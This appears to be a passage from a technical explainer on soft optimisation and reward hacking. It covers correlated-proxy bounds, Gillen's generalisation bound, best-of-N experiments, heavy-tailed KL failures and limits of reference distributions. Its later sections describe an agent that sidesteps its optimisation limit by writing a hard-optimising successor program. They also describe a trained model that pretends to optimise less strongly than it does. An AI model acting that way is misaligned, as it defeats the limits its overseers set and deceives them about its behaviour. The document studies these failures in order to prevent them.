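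The correlation between proxy and target is another possible measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r across the situations that arise under the reference policy. Outside those situations, the proxy and the true reward may differ without limit. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) then looks for the policy that does best under the worst true reward that has that correlation with the proxy.

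Their result has a simple explanation. Rescale the proxy and the true reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it, and the adversary controls only the leftover. If J is the policy's average proxy reward and D is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the reference policy, the guaranteed improvement is

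r · J − √(1 − r²) · √(D − J²)

For the ten plans, in standard deviations of true value, this gives:

| Policy | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the top plan | 0.30 | −1.43 |
| Pick equally from the top three | 0.70 | −0.19 |
| Pick from the top four at 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent | 0.78 | −0.01 |
| Let the probability rise steadily from zero for the lowest plan | 0.57 | 0.32 |

When the correlation is weaker, selection should be softer. How a policy spreads probability across the plans also matters. The quantilizer and the policy that picks from the top four both have an average estimate of 9, but the quantilizer does worse here, even though it is optimal against an adversary that adds hidden costs. The last policy's probabilities rise in a straight line with the estimate across all ten plans, so this adversary has nothing to exploit. But it selects so gently that it outperforms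 the others only when the correlation is weak.

### Gillen's bound

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, the researcher Jeremy Gillen proposed in 2023 to derive the strength from a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how badly a learned estimate does on new cases of a familiar kind. The proposal works as follows:

1. The designer starts with a reference distribution over ordinary human policies and an uncertain value estimate, which gives each policy a spread of possible values.
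2. The designer tests the estimate on ordinary cases that played no part in fitting it. The error is large whenever the estimate treated the true value as unlikely. Allowing for sampling error, the test gives an upper limit B on the average error.
3. Now take any policy distribution that multiplies no probability by more than 1/q. Add a constant C to the error so that it is never negative. The average error under the new distribution, including C, is then at most (B + C)/q.
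4. The designer collects every utility function that satisfies this limit. The harder the agent optimises, the smaller q is and the more utility functions remain possible.
5. The agent scores each policy distribution by its average value under the worst of these functions, and uses the one with the highest score.

A simplified version uses the squared error. If the root-mean-square error on ordinary plans is at most e, then under the new distribution it is at most e/√q. In the worst case every plan falls short by that much, so the guaranteed value is the average estimate minus e/√q. For the ten plans:

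| Error limit e | Top plan | Top two | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **8.42** | 8.38 | 8.09 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 6.84 | **7.26** | 7.17 | 6.59 |
| 2 | 3.68 | 5.03 | **5.35** | 5.17 |

The evidence about the caretaker's estimates determines q, so he does not have to guess it. As the estimates improve, he can safely optimise harder.

A tight limit is hard to get. Gillen mentions a theoretical bound that puts the error of a program for reading handwritten digits at about 16 per cent, when the estimated true error is 1.8 per cent. If the caretaker's limit on the squared error were similarly ten times too high, he would pick from the top five plans when he could have picked from the top two. The constant C loosens the limit further if the estimate is very confident. The test also covers only the kinds of plan that people can already evaluate, so it gives no information about plans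 that never occur in the reference distribution.

The resulting policy is often a quantilizer, but in some of Gillen's toy examples it excludes the plans with the highest estimates because those estimates are too noisy. Suppose e is 1 for nine of the ten plans, but the estimate for the top-rated plan is five times as uncertain. The caretaker then does best to choose between the plans rated 9 and 8 with equal probability.

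A commenter argued that the agent must always multiply the reference probability of every plan it uses by the same factor. Otherwise, it could raise its score without changing q by moving probability from its lowest-scoring plans to better ones that have not yet reached the limit. Gillen agreed that this explained the examples. The agent acts like a quantilizer that ranks plans by their worst-case values, though these values shift as the policy changes. So the caretaker who chooses equally between the second- and third-rated plans is still sampling from a top fraction of plans, but under this different ranking. The argument is heuristic, because moving probability between plans also changes which utility functions are considered in the worst case.

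### What the experiments found

Much of this work follows the design of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). One reward model stands in for the truth, and the experimenters train smaller proxy models on its judgements. They can then score any number of answers with both the proxy and the stand-in, and see where the true score starts to fall.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers to each. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and for some proxies a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where the true reward rose and then fell as N grew, soft best-of-N with the right setting reached the peak and stayed there. The best setting was not to select among the answers when the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout. In an artificial test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the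 proxy misleading only for the top 5 per cent of answers. From about N = 50, the tuned soft method achieved 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

This comparison is biased towards soft methods, because a designer who can tune the soft method could also have tuned N and stopped early. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports enough to separate the two. In its experiments, a small language model answered reasoning questions with known answers, and a reward model picked from up to 512 attempts. The paper's method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It subtracts a penalty from an answer's score when the prediction is poor, since this suggests an unfamiliar kind of answer. The penalty makes the method cautious, but the method is still hard in the terms used here, because it takes the answer with the highest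 remaining score.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Best-of-N, stopped at the best N | Best-of-512 | Best-of-512 with the penalty | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, stopping at the best N recovers 7.8 of the 9.6 points that the penalty gains at N = 512. On the other two benchmarks, stopping early beats the combined method at N = 512. The experimenters picked the stopping point with hindsight, so a designer who had to pick it in advance would do slightly worse.

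Choosing the most typical-looking answer and ignoring the reward model (last column) worked better on the two harder benchmarks than any of these ways of using it. The second network had seen only GSM8K questions, so it was also working outside its training. One example suggests that part of the benefit comes from formatting. The reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved that answer down to 996th out of 1,000.

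Huang and colleagues varied the quality of the reward model. They compared ordinary best-of-8,192 with their chi-squared method, using the best β for each case. With the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, the percentage changes in accuracy compared with no selection were:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
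| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

Softness prevented the harm done by the weakest reward model, but replacing that model helped nearly three times as much. With the two largest models, softness made no clear difference on this task. On two other sets of questions, the chi-squared method usually had the higher average, though many differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because each answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is already close to optimal in that case. Yu and colleagues also note that it was hard for the chi-squared method to beat best-of-N with the best choice of N.

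In these tests, a better reward model helped more than softer selection. Stopping early worked about as well as the soft methods when someone knew where to stop, but a badly chosen N does less damage with the soft methods.

The evidence for softness is somewhat stronger for agents that act over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalised training on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model. In all four, training on the proxy alone produced a policy that earned less true reward than the reference policy. Training with a penalty on the situations the agent reaches produced one that earned more. The chi-squared version of the penalty was less sensitive to its setting than the KL version and often earned more true reward.

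Liu and colleagues used the same four settings and a small grid world. Their worst-case method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and similar average true reward. The better worst-case results are unsurprising, since they trained the method for the same worst case they used to judge it. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' method became more robust when they trained its measure of departure from the reference policy more thoroughly. The original measure did not detect some visits to situations that the reference policy never reaches. In the language model test, averaging several reward models brought only a limited improvement over the reference policy.

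### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

A KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the estimates have heavy tails. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so that one plan in 10^18 has an error above a million. A caretaker follows the reference distribution 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise picks a plan with an error that large. His average estimate rises by at least 1,000, while the KL divergence is only about 0.03. If the errors are independent of the plans' true values, the true value of his choices does not rise on average. With normally distributed errors, the same policy would raise his average estimate by only about 0.009. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high estimate with very little KL divergence and no more true value than the reference policy.

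The damage depends on the penalty's shape. Under a chi-squared penalty, the caretaker's divergence would be about 5 × 10^11, because he has raised some probabilities by a factor of 10^15. Huang and colleagues use the fact that the chi-squared divergence limits a policy's average error if the errors have a finite mean square. Quantilizers and best-of-N also resist this failure because they cap the factor by which any plan's probability can rise. Best-of-100 would pick one of the extreme plans at most once in 10^16 choices. A designer who has to use a KL penalty can cap the estimates so that no single error outweighs the penalty.

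Kwa and colleagues mostly found light tails in the two reward models they tested, so this failure may be rare at present. But a designer may not notice if a new reward model has heavy tails, because the errors that matter are too rare to show up in an ordinary sample.

### Ordinary steps towards an extraordinary result

An agent that stays close to ordinary behaviour at every step can also end up far from it overall. Suppose the caretaker makes ten independent decisions and picks from the top tenth of ordinary options each time. The resulting sequence can be up to 10^10 times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. To keep that factor to 10, he could discard only the worst 21 per cent of options at each step.

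One reply, from Gillen, is to apply the limit to the whole plan. The agent first defines the soft policy over complete plans, then samples a plan one action at a time, with each action conditional on the ones before it. This looks like quantilizing each action if the actions affect the risk independently, and like quantilizing over combinations if they interact. A commenter objected that plans seldom divide exactly into steps, so the agent would have to approximate, and the approximation could bring the problem back. Gillen had not yet worked this out, but he hoped to show that some approximations barely change q, and suggested that the agent could correct the rest by rejecting some of the plans it samples.

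Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising an agent when its distribution of situations and actions differs from that of a reference policy. The usual KL penalty in training compares only the actions the two would take in the same situation. A caretaker who moves a fence outwards by an inch each morning would incur little of the usual penalty, because gardeners often adjust fences. By the end of the year, he is growing apples on a neighbour's land, where gardeners almost never are, and the penalty on the distribution would detect this. It might still miss a plan that passes only through common situations but in a harmful order, because it measures how often each situation occurs rather than comparing whole histories.

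### What the reference distribution contains

A soft optimiser repeats the faults of the ordinary behaviour it draws on, and can repeat them more often. Suppose a caretaker picks from the top hundredth of gardeners' methods, ranked by estimated result. If one gardener in 1,000 uses a poison that gets into the well, and the poisoned plots have high estimates, the caretaker may use it 10 per cent of the time, or every time if one gardener in 100 uses it.

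The reference distribution can also contain too few useful plans. If one ordinary plan in a million solves the caretaker's problem, best-of-10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of drawing such a plan. Drawing a million plans raises the chance to 63 per cent, but by then he has also drawn the rare plans with the most misleading estimates. Huang and colleagues' lower limit applies here, since no selection method can avoid the loss from poor coverage when the reward model has errors.

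Designers can improve the reference distribution by removing known harms from the examples, or by training the reference policy on good demonstrations until useful actions become common. Gillen would use a model that imitates people, or at least policies whose outcomes people can evaluate. These remedies work for tasks that people already do reasonably well. They help less with a task that nobody has managed, because nobody can demonstrate the solution and the agent would have to take actions for which its estimates are untested.

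### Successors that optimise hard

A soft optimiser may build an agent that is not soft. It is normal for an engineer to write a program that searches for the best solution, and the estimated value of doing so may be high because the program would get a lot done. If one engineer in 100 would write such a program, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could write it every time without breaking its limit, and the program would then do all the hard optimisation.

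*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* acknowledges that quantilizers do not always preserve their own softness. Gillen's best guess at a remedy was to add attainable utility preservation and penalise policies that gain much more power than the quantilizer should have. That penalty has been tried mainly in small grid worlds, and the agent would need to recognise that a program gives it power before the program runs. A commenter replied that quantilizing agents can preserve their softness and pointed to then-unpublished work by Alex Appel.

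Softness can fail in a related way during training. Gillen warns that a model trained to act softly might develop its own goal and satisfy the training process by pretending to optimise less strongly than it does. A limit on the trained behaviour would not reveal this, because it would look right during training.

### The pressure to turn the strength up

Even when a soft optimiser works, its owner has a reason to make it optimise harder. With an error limit of 1, moving from the top two plans to the top plan raises the caretaker's average estimate from 9.5 to 10. That gain is visible, but the accompanying fall in guaranteed value, from 7.26 to 6.84, is not. A commenter on Gillen's proposal pointed out that each small increase in optimisation does little harm, so people may not learn that they have passed the danger point until it is too late. Everyone who builds such agents would also have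 to coordinate on a limit to how hard the agents optimise.

Gillen replied that there is less temptation to bypass the limit when evidence determines q than when a designer picks it by hand. A designer who wants a stronger agent can get one legitimately by improving the value estimate, and the expected damage from selecting errors should stay about constant as the estimate and the agent improve together. But he accepts that the limit will restrict what the agent can do and that people will still be tempted to bypass it. The reply is also weaker when the bound is loose. An engineer who knows that the official error limit is ten times too high has a good argument for ignoring it, but no equally good way to work out how far to depart from it.
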